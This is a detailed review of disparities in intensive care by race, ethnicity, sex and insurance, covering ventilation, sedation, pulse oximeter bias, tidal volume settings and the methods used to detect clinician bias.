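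Mohammed and colleagues looked for the same gap among 23,914 admissions for sepsis at the Boston hospital, and their results are less stable. They combined Asian, Black and Hispanic patients into one group. Among patients whose breathing met the study's criteria for ventilation on the first day, 56.6% of the combined group and 57.4% of White patients received it. After adjustment, the machine-learning method XGBoost gave an odds ratio of 0.87, while a standard regression gave 1.01, or almost no gap. For Black patients alone, the regression gave 1.16 on the first day, meaning higher odds of ventilation than for White patients, but 0.86 over four days.

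The paper considers whether bias grew over the stay. But the four-day analysis included only patients who spent at least five days in the ICU, so it compared a different and probably sicker group. That analysis's clearest result was for Hispanic patients, whose odds ratio was 0.71 (0.61 to 0.94). Asian patients did not differ clearly from White patients in any of the periods. The published intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because the researchers obtained them by dividing the same patients in different ways and refitting the models.

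Mohammed and colleagues argue that unrecorded clinical differences must be negligible because their models accurately predicted who would receive treatment (0.91 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect). But a model can predict most decisions correctly and still lack a factor that differs between groups. Some of the accuracy may also be circular, because for treated patients the models used measurements from the day treatment began, including the SOFA score, which depends partly on breathing support.

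The same study found no overall gap in dialysis (odds ratio 1.00) and suggests that clearer guidelines on when to start dialysis leave less room for bias. This explanation would fit the lack of an agreed threshold for intubation, but it fits less well with the evidence on sex, since women in Sweden, Australia and New Zealand received less dialysis than comparable men.

### Whether less ventilation costs lives

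Abdelmalek and colleagues also used their model to predict how many Asian, Black and Hispanic patients would have died within 28 days if doctors had intubated them at the rate for White patients. Predicted mortality did not change for the average patient. For patients breathing pure oxygen through high-flow nasal prongs, who have little other support left to try, the predicted odds ratios for death with intubation at the White rate were 0.97 for Asian, 0.96 for Black and 0.94 for Hispanic patients. All three intervals included 1.

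Suppose that 30% of Hispanic patients in this condition die. An odds ratio of 0.94 would lower that to about 29%. The interval runs from 0.89 to 1.01, so the data are compatible with saving anywhere from no patients to two or three in every hundred. A gap in treatment could therefore cause deaths among the few sickest patients without showing up in the average.

Such predictions depend on a correct estimate of how much a ventilator helps. In *Evaluating equitable care in the ICU*, Struja, Matos and colleagues (2025) estimated this from 19,419 sepsis admissions in MIMIC-IV. To imitate a randomized trial, they compared patients who started a treatment within 24 hours with those who did not, and adjusted for differences between them. Ventilation had the same estimated effect on hospital deaths in White patients as in Asian, Black and Hispanic patients combined. On average, it had no measurable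 benefit in either group.

If the average benefit of ventilation really is near zero, a group that receives somewhat less of it loses little, and some White patients may be receiving ventilation they don't need. But doctors ventilate patients they expect to get worse. If the records don't fully capture that judgment, ventilated patients will have been sicker than they appear, and the estimate can miss a real benefit. The average can also be zero because ventilation saves some patients and injures others.

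In Healio (2024), Abdelmalek and colleagues propose that doctors use physiological thresholds to decide when to intubate, alongside measures against implicit bias. A shared threshold would probably narrow the gap in intubation rates, but it could do so by raising the rate for some patients or lowering it for others. Yarnell, who also worked on this study, had found with other colleagues that stricter and looser thresholds had opposite predicted effects on deaths in Boston and Amsterdam, so it is unclear which threshold hospitals should adopt.

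### Patients who died and patients who survived

*Influence of Race on Inpatient Treatment Intensity at the End of Life* found opposite racial gaps in hospital treatment among patients who died and those who survived. It used hospital bills from 1989 to 1999 for people aged 65 or over in Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people. It compared the hospital treatment that 976,220 patients who died and 845,306 who survived received over 12 months.

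| Patients and treatment | Black patients | Other patients | Adjusted odds ratio, Black patients against others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died: entered an ICU | 49.3% | 47.4% | 1.0 |
| Died: had an intensive procedure | 49.6% | 42.8% | 1.1 |
| Survived: entered an ICU | 31.2% | 32.4% | 0.93 |
| Survived: had an intensive procedure | 36.6% | 44.2% | 0.72 |

During the final hospital stay alone, the odds ratio for an intensive procedure was even higher, at 1.23. The reversal comes largely from the types of procedure. Patients who died had mostly received life-sustaining treatments, which Black patients received more often, while survivors had mostly received heart and orthopedic procedures, which Black patients received less often. Black patients may therefore have had less access to operations that restore health and more exposure to treatment that prolongs dying.

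Studies that include only people who died can show more ventilation in a group that doctors ventilate less. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 White patients and ventilates 100, of whom 40 die. Another 160 die without a ventilator, many of them very old and incurably ill. So 40 of the 200 White patients who died, or 20%, had received ventilation. The hospital also admits 1,000 younger Black patients and ventilates 80, of whom 32 die. Another 68 die without a ventilator, so 32 of the 100 Black patients who died, or 32%, had received ventilation. A researcher who saw only the deaths would conclude that Black patients received more ventilation, although they received less and the risk of death on the ventilator was the same in both groups.

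Doctors also make these decisions without knowing who will die. A study of deaths excludes patients saved by a ventilator, so it includes only the unsuccessful attempts. Such studies can describe how people die, including whether they spend their last days on machines, but they are a poor guide to who receives ventilation when it might help.

*Asian American Medicare Beneficiaries Disproportionately Receive Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (Jia, Leiter and colleagues, 2021) examined Medicare patients who died between 2000 and 2017 after a hospital stay in their last 30 days. In traditional Medicare, 25.9% of 28,430 Asian patients had received ventilation, compared with 16.3% of 2.1 million White patients (adjusted odds ratio 1.42, 1.38 to 1.47). The gap narrowed from about ten percentage points to seven over the period because ventilation became more common among White patients.

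The odds ratio also varied with the reason for admission. It was 1.32 for cancer, 1.75 for heart failure, 1.93 for dementia and 2.25 for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Doctors can often foresee death from cancer more easily than from heart or lung disease, which may give families more time to agree on limits to treatment. Asian patients were less likely to be in hospice care when they died (22.5% against 31.6%) and more likely to die in hospital (62.1% against 51.4%).

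This result is compatible with the lower ventilation rate that Abdelmalek and colleagues found for Asian patients. Abdelmalek and colleagues followed adults of all ages from the start of intensive care, including the large majority who survived, while Jia and colleagues looked back at the care of patients who had died. Both gaps could exist at the same hospital if doctors were slower to intubate Asian patients in general but also slower to discuss stopping treatment with those near death.

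Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the patients wanted this care. They cite evidence that intensive treatment near death may go against many Asian Americans' wishes, but also studies in which older Asian patients held mixed views, and they suggest that relatives' preferences may sometimes prevail. The end-of-life findings make it less likely that the ICU gap arose because Asian and Black patients refused breathing tubes more often than White patients. If they had, one would expect them to have received less life-sustaining treatment before death, but they received more.

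### Counting everyone in the hospital

COVID-19 allowed researchers to compare groups with the same disease, but the results again depended on which patients a study started with. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Rates of COVID-19–Associated Hospitalization* analyzed a sample of 25,281 US hospital patients from the first year of the pandemic. Griffee, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Race and ethnicity in the COVID-19 Critical Care Consortium*, used an international registry of ICU patients. Neither set of figures below is adjusted for how ill the patients were.

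| US patients with COVID-19 | Received invasive ventilation, all hospital patients | Received invasive ventilation, ICU registry |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 16.3% | 89% (51 of 57) |
| Asian | 17.8% (includes Pacific Islanders) | 84% (21 of 25) |
| Black | 12.9% | 63% (241 of 382) |
| Hispanic or Latino | 17.0% | 79% (175 of 221) |
| White | 10.7% | 72% (332 of 459) |

Among all hospitalized patients, Black patients were ventilated somewhat more often than White patients, though chance could explain that difference. Among those in the ICU registry, they were ventilated less often. The higher rates among all hospitalized Asian and Latino patients probably partly reflect greater need, since more of them also entered intensive care. A group whose members come to hospital later in their illness will need ventilation more often, even if doctors are slower to intubate them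 than equally ill White patients.

The registry figures are fragile. With only 25 Asian patients, each one accounts for four percentage points. Hospitals left many items about treatment blank, and Griffee and colleagues question whether the registry can support comparisons of treatment. In Australia, the registry had ventilation data for only 223 of 1,531 patients. The ventilation rate there was 95% for South Asian patients (18 of 19), 68% for White patients (39 of 57) and 38% for East Asian patients (8 of 21). The one South African hospital in the registry ventilated all its patients, so its data could not show a difference between groups.

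Evidence from outside the United States is sparse, partly because many countries do not record ethnicity. The registry's forms for Italy and Spain had no field for it. Another Spanish registry did record it, and *Ethnicity and Clinical Outcomes in Patients Hospitalized for COVID-19 in Spain* reports that 10.1% of Latin American and 7.0% of European patients received invasive ventilation. After adjustment for demographic differences, the odds ratio for Latin American patients compared with Europeans was 1.43 (1.21 to 1.71). The adjustment did not include severity, so Latin American patients may have been ventilated more often because they were sicker. North African, sub-Saharan African and Asian patients did not differ clearly from Europeans.

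Similar results appear in other diseases. In 2026, *Factors Associated With Mechanical Ventilation in Patients Hospitalized With Hepatic Encephalopathy* examined US hospital patients with confusion or coma caused by liver disease. Compared with White patients, the odds ratio for ventilation was 1.17 for Black patients and 1.20 for Asian or Pacific Islander patients. The study adjusted for diagnoses and complications such as sepsis, but billing records cannot show how deeply unconscious a patient was, which is often the reason for ventilation. *Comparing Respiratory Support Modalities in Pediatric Asthma Exacerbation* found mixed results in children with asthma. Two studies reported more invasive ventilation in Black children than in White children, another found no difference, and Hispanic children generally received less.

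Mohammed and colleagues attribute such conflicting findings to the poor clinical detail in billing records. That is probably part of the explanation, but the choice of which patients to study also matters. A study of all hospital patients combines the risk of becoming critically ill with the decision to intubate. A study of ICU patients comes closer to isolating that decision, but it misses patients whom doctors should have admitted to the ICU and did not.

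### Sedation after intubation

Most people on a ventilator receive sedatives because the tube is uncomfortable and frightening. Nurses score the depth of sedation on the Richmond scale, which runs from +4 for a combative patient to −5 for one who does not respond even to touch. At −3 and below, patients respond only slightly to a voice or not at all. Deep sedation in the first two days is associated with more time on the ventilator and higher mortality, although sicker patients may also need deeper sedation.

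*Associations of race with sedation depth among mechanically ventilated adults* (Ramadurai, Kohn and colleagues, 2023) covers 3,337 Black and White patients who spent at least 24 hours on a ventilator in 12 ICUs at five hospitals in one US health system. Black patients were deeply sedated for 44% of the first 48 hours and White patients for 41%, a difference that chance could explain. After adjustment for severity, surgery, chronic illness and other factors, the figures were 48% and 43%. That five-point gap (2 to 7) is nearly two and a half hours of deep sedation.

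Many patients spent either almost none or almost all of the 48-hour period in deep sedation, so averages obscure the pattern. The adjusted chance of staying deeply sedated for all 48 hours was 16% for Black patients and 12% for White patients. The records did not include the sedation depth doctors ordered, so the gap could come from the orders, from how nurses gave the drugs or from how they scored patients' sedation.

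The study does not show that the extra sedation caused harm. Black and White patients spent about the same time on the ventilator (medians of 3.4 and 3.5 days), and Black patients left the hospital sooner and were less likely to have a tracheostomy, an opening in the neck for long-term breathing support. But Ramadurai and colleagues did not adjust these outcomes, and the median age of Black patients was four years lower. They also point out that a shorter stay or fewer tracheostomies does not necessarily mean better care.

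The gap was much larger for Hispanic patients with ARDS, a severe lung inflammation. In *Ethnic Disparities in Deep Sedation of Patients with Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, Armstrong-Hough, Lin and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed a trial of muscle-paralyzing drugs at 48 US hospitals. They used only the control group, because doctors must deeply sedate anyone they paralyze. On a given day, the odds of deep sedation were 4.98 times as high for Hispanic patients as for non-Hispanic White patients.

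If White patients were deeply sedated on 70% of days, an odds ratio of 4.98 would imply 92% for Hispanic patients, and the interval of 2.02 to 12.28 would imply anything from 82% to 97%. The interval is wide because the study had only 505 patients, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2024). Thomas Valley, one of the researchers, said in that article that they had wanted to know why Hispanic patients with respiratory failure die more often, but that it remains unclear whether sedation plays a part.

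Deep sedation may also affect whether people can live independently after intensive care. epocrates' *Deep sedation during ventilation linked to loss of independence post-ICU* (2025) summarizes a study of 10,204 ventilated adults in New York who had lived independently before they fell ill. Those who spent much of their first week deeply sedated were 18% more likely to die in hospital or go into long-term care. The study adjusted for other factors but could not rule out that some of these patients needed deep sedation because they were sicker.

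### Language barriers

Armstrong-Hough and colleagues suggest that language barriers are one reason Hispanic patients are sedated more deeply. A nurse who cannot explain to a frightened patient why there is a tube in his throat, or ask him where it hurts, may sedate him sooner. But language barriers cannot explain the gap Ramadurai and colleagues found, because 98% of their Black patients and 97% of their White patients preferred English.

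Language could also affect the decision to intubate, because staff judge drowsiness and confusion partly by talking with the patient. *Addressing Language Barriers in the Intensive Care Unit* reports that 25 million US residents have limited English and warns that poor communication can distort a neurological examination. It also notes that little research has examined the problem in intensive care.

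*A health equity monitoring framework based on process mining* used MIMIC-IV to reconstruct the order and timing of sepsis care. Patients who did not speak English waited longer for ventilation. But 21% of these patients were Hispanic, compared with 1% of English speakers, so the researchers could not separate the effect of language from that of ethnicity. These patients may also have waited longer because they deteriorated later.

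English proficiency overlaps with race and ethnicity, which matters when researchers adjust for it. In the sepsis study by Mohammed and colleagues, 37% of Asian patients and 40% of Hispanic patients were proficient in English, compared with 88% of Black and 95% of White patients. Because the models adjusted for proficiency, their results leave out at least some of any gap caused by staff and patients not understanding each other. A hospital trying to fix the gap would need to know about that part, since interpreters might help.

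### Differences between hospitals

A racial gap in treatment can arise even if every hospital treats patients of all races alike. Suppose one hospital ventilates 20% of its ICU patients and another ventilates 10%, regardless of race. If 80% of White patients and 40% of Black patients go to the first hospital and the rest go to the second, 18% of White patients and 14% of Black patients will receive ventilation. Researchers compare patients within the same hospital, then compare hospitals with each other, to separate racial differences in treatment within hospitals from differences between hospitals. Differences between hospitals cannot explain a gap in MIMIC-IV because all its patients went to one hospital.

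*Variation in Clinical Treatment and Outcomes by Race Among US Veterans* compared treatment for COVID-19 both within and between hospitals. Within the same hospital, Black veterans were about as likely as White veterans to enter intensive care but less likely to receive noninvasive ventilation (odds ratio 0.82). Hospitals that served a higher proportion of Black veterans used noninvasive ventilation less (0.72) and invasive ventilation more (1.64, with a wide interval of 1.02 to 2.62). They were also much less likely to turn patients face down (0.25), a simple way to improve oxygen levels. These hospitals might therefore have used invasive ventilation more because they used the alternatives less.

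The sorting of patients between hospitals also appears in studies of sedation and end-of-life care. Hospitals that enrolled at least one Hispanic patient in the ARDS trial deeply sedated their trial patients, across all ethnicities, on 85.8% of ventilator days, compared with 65.5% at other hospitals. In the older Medicare study, the number of Black patients a hospital treated strongly predicted how intensively it treated people at the end of life. But differences between hospitals explained little of the gap for Asian Medicare patients who died between 2011 and 2017. Their odds ratio for ventilation was 1.55 overall and 1.51 when Jia and colleagues compared patients within the same hospital.

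The American Thoracic Society's *Hospitals Caring for Diverse Patient Populations Have Higher Mechanical Ventilation Mortality* (2024) describes a study of 161,560 patients who received ventilation for pneumonia or sepsis in 2018 and 2019 at 1,045 hospitals in seven states. The researchers divided the hospitals into four groups by their share of patients of color. Adjusted mortality was higher at the more diverse hospitals for all patients, including White patients.

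In the same study, 37.6% of Black women and 36.0% of White men died. The adjusted gap between the two groups did not clearly vary with hospital diversity. Gwenyth Day, who led the work, attributes the higher mortality at diverse hospitals to strain, perhaps from low staffing, scarce resources or less generous insurance payments. Patients at these hospitals may also have been sicker in ways the adjustment missed. If strain is the cause, training doctors to recognize their own bias would do little to lower mortality, while more money and staff might help patients of every race.

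Hospitals can sometimes transfer patients to better equipped ones. US law requires hospitals to stabilize anyone who comes to the emergency department, regardless of ability to pay, but after admission, a hospital asked to take a transfer may ask about insurance before it accepts. *Health Insurance and Interhospital Transfer for Critically Ill Patients With Respiratory Failure* (Harlan, Ghous and colleagues, 2025) covers 703,392 admissions of ventilated patients at 824 hospitals between 2017 and 2021. After adjustment, hospitals transferred 3.2% of uninsured patients and 5.6% of those with commercial insurance, an odds ratio of 0.56. Uninsured patients were also more likely to die or be discharged to hospice (42.4% against 37.0%).

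Fewer transfers probably don't explain all of those deaths. Patients on Medicare or Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, also had lower odds of transfer than commercially insured patients (odds ratios 0.72 and 0.69), yet their mortality was about the same. Uninsured patients may arrive later in an illness, or have long-standing conditions that were never diagnosed or recorded.

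Insurance could contribute to racial gaps because coverage differs widely between groups. In the sedation study's five hospitals, 29% of Black patients and 9% of White patients had Medicaid. In the transfer study, hospitals transferred 3.8% of Black patients and 4.5% of White patients before adjustment. But Harlan and colleagues found similar differences by insurance within racial and ethnic groups, so race and ethnicity do not fully explain the insurance gap.

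## Measurement studies: oxygen sensors, body height and ventilator settings

Care can be unequal across groups even when a hospital uses the same oxygen sensor and the same initial ventilator setting for every patient, because the sensor or the setting can suit some bodies better than others. Researchers can study this kind of inequality more directly than they can study doctors' motives, because they can check the sensor against a blood test and the setting against a formula.

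### How a pulse oximeter estimates oxygen

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a fingertip, that shines red and infrared light into the tissue and measures how much comes out. Hemoglobin absorbs more red light when it has no oxygen attached, so blood that is short of oxygen lets less red light through. Skin and other tissue absorb light too, but the amount of blood in the finger rises and falls with each heartbeat. For each color, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part. It then divides the red result by the infrared result and converts this ratio into an oxygen saturation, using a curve based on earlier experiments.

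In practice, dividing by the steady part does not completely cancel out the effect of skin color. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs much more red light than infrared. In *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on Hampshire pigs, which have both dark and pale skin, so the same blood flows under both. When the pigs' oxygen level changed, the red signal and the sensor's output both responded less under dark skin. In a patient, a weaker response would make a dangerous fall in oxygen look smaller than it is. The experiment supports the melanin explanation, but the team used a sensor it had built itself, so the results do not show how large the error is in hospital devices.

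To measure that error, researchers record the oximeter's reading and draw blood from an artery at the same moment. A laboratory machine then measures the sample's oxygen saturation directly. Doctors cannot rely on such samples all the time, because the needle is often painful and each sample shows the saturation at only one moment. Putcha and colleagues cite a study of emergency patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in which only 1.1% had an arterial sample. ICU patients are easier to study because they often already have a tube in an artery.

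### Hidden hypoxemia

Hidden hypoxemia is low blood oxygen that the finger sensor, or pulse oximeter, misses because it reads too high. Researchers usually define it as an arterial saturation below 88% when the oximeter shows at least 92%. The first reports that oximeters perform poorly in people with darker skin are nearly 40 years old, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The problem drew wide attention only in 2020, when Michael Sjoding of the University of Michigan and his colleagues published a study of more than 10,000 patients (MDedge, *Pulse oximeters lead to less oxygen supplementation for people of color*). The study's main result was that 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients with oximeter readings of 92% to 96% had hidden hypoxemia, according to *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors.

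Researchers at Vanderbilt found a similar ratio among 1,024 patients who received invasive ventilation between 2018 and 2021. VUMC News, the medical center's news service, reports that at readings of 92% to 96%, low blood oxygen was three times as frequent in Black patients as in White patients, and excessively high blood oxygen was twice as frequent. The sensor's readings were probably also more scattered in Black patients, because a sensor that only read too high would not produce both results.

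Both studies compared races, although the suspected cause is skin pigment, which varies widely within each race. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin color itself in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, using an instrument that records light reflected from the back of the hand. They compared 11,018 oximeter readings with arterial samples in 903 ventilated patients across 24 English ICUs. At the same arterial saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin, depending on the device.

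Even a small difference in average oximeter readings between light and dark skin can matter, because doctors act on thresholds. For example, a group of patients might all have a true saturation of 92%, and an oximeter's readings might mostly fall within two points of their average. If the average reading is 92% in light skin and 93.5% in dark skin, about 16% of readings in light skin and 40% in dark skin will be above 94%. Martin and colleagues found that when arterial saturation was 92% or lower, oximeters still read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements in light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% in dark skin, depending on the device.

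All five devices read too low when patients had plenty of oxygen and too high when they had little. Darker skin raised the readings at every oxygen level, which made them more accurate in well-oxygenated patients and less accurate in patients with low oxygen. Patients with dark skin therefore had more missed hypoxemia but fewer false alarms. False alarms can also do harm by leading to oxygen or other treatment that the patient doesn't need.

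The devices were inexpensive models that the English health service had given to COVID-19 patients for use at home. The team did not test the patients' hospital sensors, which stayed on throughout. Evidence from US intensive care supports the same conclusion. The American College of Cardiology's *EquiOx* (2025) describes a study of 631 ICU patients in San Francisco, and the College's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) summarizes the results. Readings were often too low and only 20% were too high, but readings that were too high were more common in patients with dark skin, Black patients, and patients with poor circulation or low blood oxygen. Only 14% of the patients had dark skin, according to MIMS's *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance*, so the study is less informative about them than its size suggests.

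Other studies have found no problem. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* compared 4,030 pairs of readings from 579 patients and found no clinically significant link between the size of the error and skin tone. In a systematic review, *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, nine of 18 prospective clinical studies reported no inaccuracy related to skin tone. The largest of those nine had 400 participants, only one of whom had dark skin. Average error is also a poor guide to missed hypoxemia, because a sensor that reads low in well-oxygenated patients and high in poorly oxygenated ones can still have a small average error.

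Accuracy may also differ between devices. Respiratory Therapy reports that Masimo, which makes hospital oximeters, announced a small ICU study in which its device produced no hidden hypoxemia. Martin and colleagues cite another ICU study, of 12 patients, in which a hospital device approved by the US regulator gave considerably too high readings in patients with dark skin. Both studies are too small to establish how hospital sensors perform in general.

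A wrong reading can change treatment. Under one rule, doctors should intubate when the SF ratio (saturation divided by the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled gas) falls below 98. A patient breathing 90% oxygen with a true saturation of 87% has a ratio of 97 and should be intubated. If the sensor shows 90%, the ratio comes out as 100 and the patient stays on the mask. MDedge describes a later study that linked sensor errors to less supplemental oxygen for patients of color. It is harder to establish how much these errors cause changes in ventilation, and paired readings alone are not enough.

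### The regulator's response

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, warned in 2021 that skin pigment can affect oximeters. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* lists later steps, including expert meetings in 2022 and 2024 and draft guidance, issued on January 7, 2025, on how manufacturers should test and label the devices. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) marks the draft as not for implementation, and even the final version would contain only recommendations, which manufacturers would not have to follow.

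The guidance has not advanced much since then. On October 1, 2026, the agency published its priorities for the coming fiscal year. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing the oximeter guidance is on the second-tier list, for documents the agency will publish if resources permit. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* sets a goal of acting on 80% of drafts within three years after comments close. Comments on this draft were due by March 10, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), so the agency could wait until March 2028 and still meet its goal.

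The draft recommends testing devices on at least 150 participants with a wide range of skin tones, whereas the current international standard requires only ten people and does not mention skin tone. Martin and colleagues argue that the draft is still too lenient because it would allow a difference of 1.5 percentage points between light and dark skin, about as much as the worst of the English devices showed.

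They also criticize the usual measure of accuracy, the root-mean-square error, which combines all errors, high or low, into one number. In their data, it showed no consistent pattern across skin tones, even though rates of missed hypoxemia differed greatly. Manufacturers still advertise it. In July 2026, *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reported that Philips had received clearance for a sensor with an error of 1.6% by this measure "across diverse skin tones." That figure does not measure how often the sensor misses low oxygen in patients with dark skin.

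### Breath size and predicted body weight

After intubation, doctors must choose the tidal volume, which is the amount of gas the ventilator delivers with each breath. Breaths that are too large can injure the lungs. Since a landmark trial in 2000 showed this in patients with ARDS, doctors have moved toward smaller breaths, often for other patients too. The right volume depends on the size of the lungs, which is related to height and sex but does not increase when a person gains weight. Doctors therefore calculate a predicted body weight, in kilograms:

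- men: 50 + 0.91 × (height in cm − 152.4);
- women: 45.5 + 0.91 × (height in cm − 152.4).

A common upper limit is 8 mL per kilogram of predicted weight. The table shows what happens when a doctor sets the ventilator to 450 mL without doing the calculation.

| Patient | Predicted body weight | Dose from a 450 mL breath | Largest breath within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 160 cm | 52.4 kg | 8.6 mL/kg | 419 mL |
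| Man, 160 cm | 56.9 kg | 7.9 mL/kg | 455 mL |
| Woman, 178 cm | 68.8 kg | 6.5 mL/kg | 550 mL |
| Man, 178 cm | 73.3 kg | 6.1 mL/kg | 586 mL |

The shorter woman gets a breath 40% larger for her predicted weight than the taller man. Most of that difference comes from height, since a man of 160 cm would get 7.9 mL/kg. The rest comes from the 4.5 kg difference between the two formulas, which matters more in short people because it is a larger share of their predicted weight.

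Doctors seem to choose round numbers when they set the volume of each breath. Self, Kennis and colleagues (2023), in *Disparities Exist in the Application of Low Tidal-volume Ventilation*, studied 1,029 patients intubated in three US emergency departments between 2016 and 2019. The first setting was 400, 450 or 500 mL for 82% of them. The breath was too large, at more than 8 mL/kg, for 160 of 321 women (50%) but only 51 of 708 men (7%). It was too large for 86 of 274 Hispanic patients (31%), compared with 17% of the others. Black patients got oversized breaths less often than White patients (12% versus 18%).

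The Hispanic gap disappeared when Self and colleagues adjusted for height, weight and sex. Hispanic patients were more often short, and nothing else about their ethnicity seems to have affected the setting. The gap between women and men remained after adjustment for height, but doctors may have treated women and men of the same height alike. If they gave both 450 mL, the women would receive more per kilogram because their predicted weight is lower.

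Staff changed the initial ventilator volume for only 18% of patients in the emergency department, and some of those changes raised a suitable volume above the limit. The study may understate the problem because it excluded people 152 cm or shorter, for whom a standard volume is most likely to be too large.

### Separating height from sex in the ICU

Swart, Deliberato and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of sex on use of low tidal volume ventilation*, looked for the cause of the gap among 8,207 patients in eICU and MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database. All had spent at least two days on a ventilator between 2001 and 2015. Over those years, the share of patients whose typical breath was within the 8 mL/kg limit rose from 5% to 50% among women and from 12% to 78% among men, so the gap widened even though care improved for both.

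Women were about 28 percentage points less likely than men to get suitably small breaths. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a gap runs through an intermediate factor, attributed essentially all of this difference to height. The direct effect of sex was −0.7 percentage points, with an interval from −3.8 to 2.5. Doctors gave women smaller breaths than men, with a median of 472 mL compared with 550 mL on the first day, but the reduction was not large enough. Relative to patients' actual weight, the breaths were the same for both sexes (6.4 mL/kg), so doctors may have been judging body size instead of calculating lung size.

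*Sex Differences in Use of Low Tidal Volume Ventilation in COVID-19* used a stricter limit of 6 mL/kg and found that 23% of women and 34% of men received low tidal volumes on the first day. Height was again the main reason for the gap. It lowered women's chance of receiving a low volume by 17.5 percentage points, while the remaining effect of sex raised it by 7.5 points.

Height may matter differently for women and men, however. Samanta, Ercole and colleagues (2023), in *Low Tidal Volume Ventilation Is Poorly Implemented for Patients*, analyzed 5,466 British patients and 7,384 US patients from eICU. Women shorter than about 160 cm in the British records, or 165 cm in the US records, were less likely to get low tidal volumes than men of the same height. These cut-offs include 41% of the British women and 62% of the American women, but fewer than 8% of the men in either country. Giving everyone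 a standard breath would produce this pattern by itself, since the difference between the formulas for women and men matters most in short people.

In the same study, non-White patients were more likely than White patients to receive low volumes, with adjusted odds ratios of 1.63 in Britain and 1.33 in the United States. These results and the figures for Black patients in the emergency study make a general racial bias in breath size unlikely.

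*Management and outcomes in women and men weaning from invasive mechanical ventilation* used data from ICUs in 50 countries and found that the sex gap extends well beyond Britain and the United States. Early in their treatment, women whose breathing the ventilator fully controlled received breaths averaging 8.6 mL/kg, compared with 7.7 for men. Among patients with more severe lung failure, sex had no separate effect, although shorter patients still received larger breaths for their size. The paper suggests that doctors follow protocols more closely when patients' lungs are worse. But Samanta and colleagues found that women received larger breaths for their size than men at every level of severity, so protocols may not be enough to close the gap in ordinary practice.

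It is less certain how much harm the larger breaths do. In Britain, patients given low volumes died at a lower rate over 30 days (hazard ratio 0.86, 0.76 to 0.97), and the US result was similar but weaker. Self and colleagues found no difference in mortality, though patients given suitable breaths spent about two more of the first 28 days out of hospital. Doctors may have given some patients larger breaths for medical reasons, such as a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the setting.

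Even if height explains the whole gap, the gap is still a disparity, because shorter women have no medical need for larger breaths. A gap caused by height is also easier to fix than one caused by prejudice. Staff could measure each patient with a tape and let the ventilator or the ordering software calculate the volume. Lowering the standard setting for everyone would work less well. A breath of 364 mL would stay within the limit for a woman of 152.4 cm, but it would give a man of 190 cm only 4.3 mL/kg, and the ventilator would have to deliver breaths faster to compensate.

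### What the errors leave in the records

An oximeter that reads too high puts a false value in the chart. Anyone who later compares patients by their charts will match a Black patient whose true saturation is 87% with a White patient whose true saturation is 91%, because both charts show 91%. If doctors treated the two alike, the records would show equal care for equal illness, although the Black patient was sicker. An arterial sample would reveal the error if someone ordered one. Researchers can't easily correct readings without an arterial sample because, according to *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites*, hospitals do not consistently record skin tone. Correcting by race would introduce new errors, because skin color varies widely within each group.

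The recorded tidal volume is usually accurate, but nothing marks an excessive one as a mistake. Thousands of charts in which short women receive 450 or 500 mL make those settings look like normal practice, and nothing would lead a model trained to copy doctors to treat them otherwise. A researcher can recalculate the dose if the chart contains the patient's height. But staff often estimate height, because it is hard to measure someone who is lying down, and they tend to overestimate it in short people. If they enter 165 cm for a woman who is 160 cm tall, a 450 mL breath appears in the records as 7.9 mL/kg, just within the limit, when she is receiving 8.6 mL/kg.

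## Experiments and recorded conversations that test clinician bias

Hospital records rarely show why a doctor admitted one patient and not another. Experiments can test for bias by presenting doctors with patients who are identical except for sex or race and comparing the doctors' decisions. Several teams have done this for intensive care, using written cases or actors. Others have measured doctors' unconscious associations or recorded their conversations with patients' families.

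### Implicit bias and how researchers test for it

*Implicit bias in healthcare professionals* (FitzGerald and Hurst, 2017) describes implicit biases as associations outside conscious awareness that lead people to judge someone negatively for an irrelevant characteristic, such as race or gender. Implicit bias is a popular explanation for gaps in care because a doctor can have it while sincerely believing in equal treatment.

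The usual measure is the implicit association test, a computer sorting task. In the race version, people sort faces of Black and White adults and words such as "joy" and "evil" as fast as they can. In one round, White faces share a key with pleasant words, and in another, Black faces do. Someone who is faster in the first round gets a pro-White score. Scores run from −2 to 2, and anything above 0.35 counts as at least a moderate pro-White bias. Gonzalez, Ark and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Implicit Bias and Communication Among Physicians in a Simulated Environment*, gave the test to 60 early-career physicians in New York. White physicians averaged 0.42, Asian physicians 0.45 and the four Black physicians −0.07. *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* cites a review of earlier studies in which between 42% and 100% of health workers showed an anti-Black bias.

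The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people associate words and faces, which may have little to do with how they treat patients. To study decisions, researchers write cases, or vignettes, in which they change only the patient's sex or race, and randomly assign each doctor one version. If doctors admit John more often than Jane, the difference is due to either the patient's sex or chance, and a large sample makes chance an unlikely explanation. Researchers now give similar vignettes to language models.

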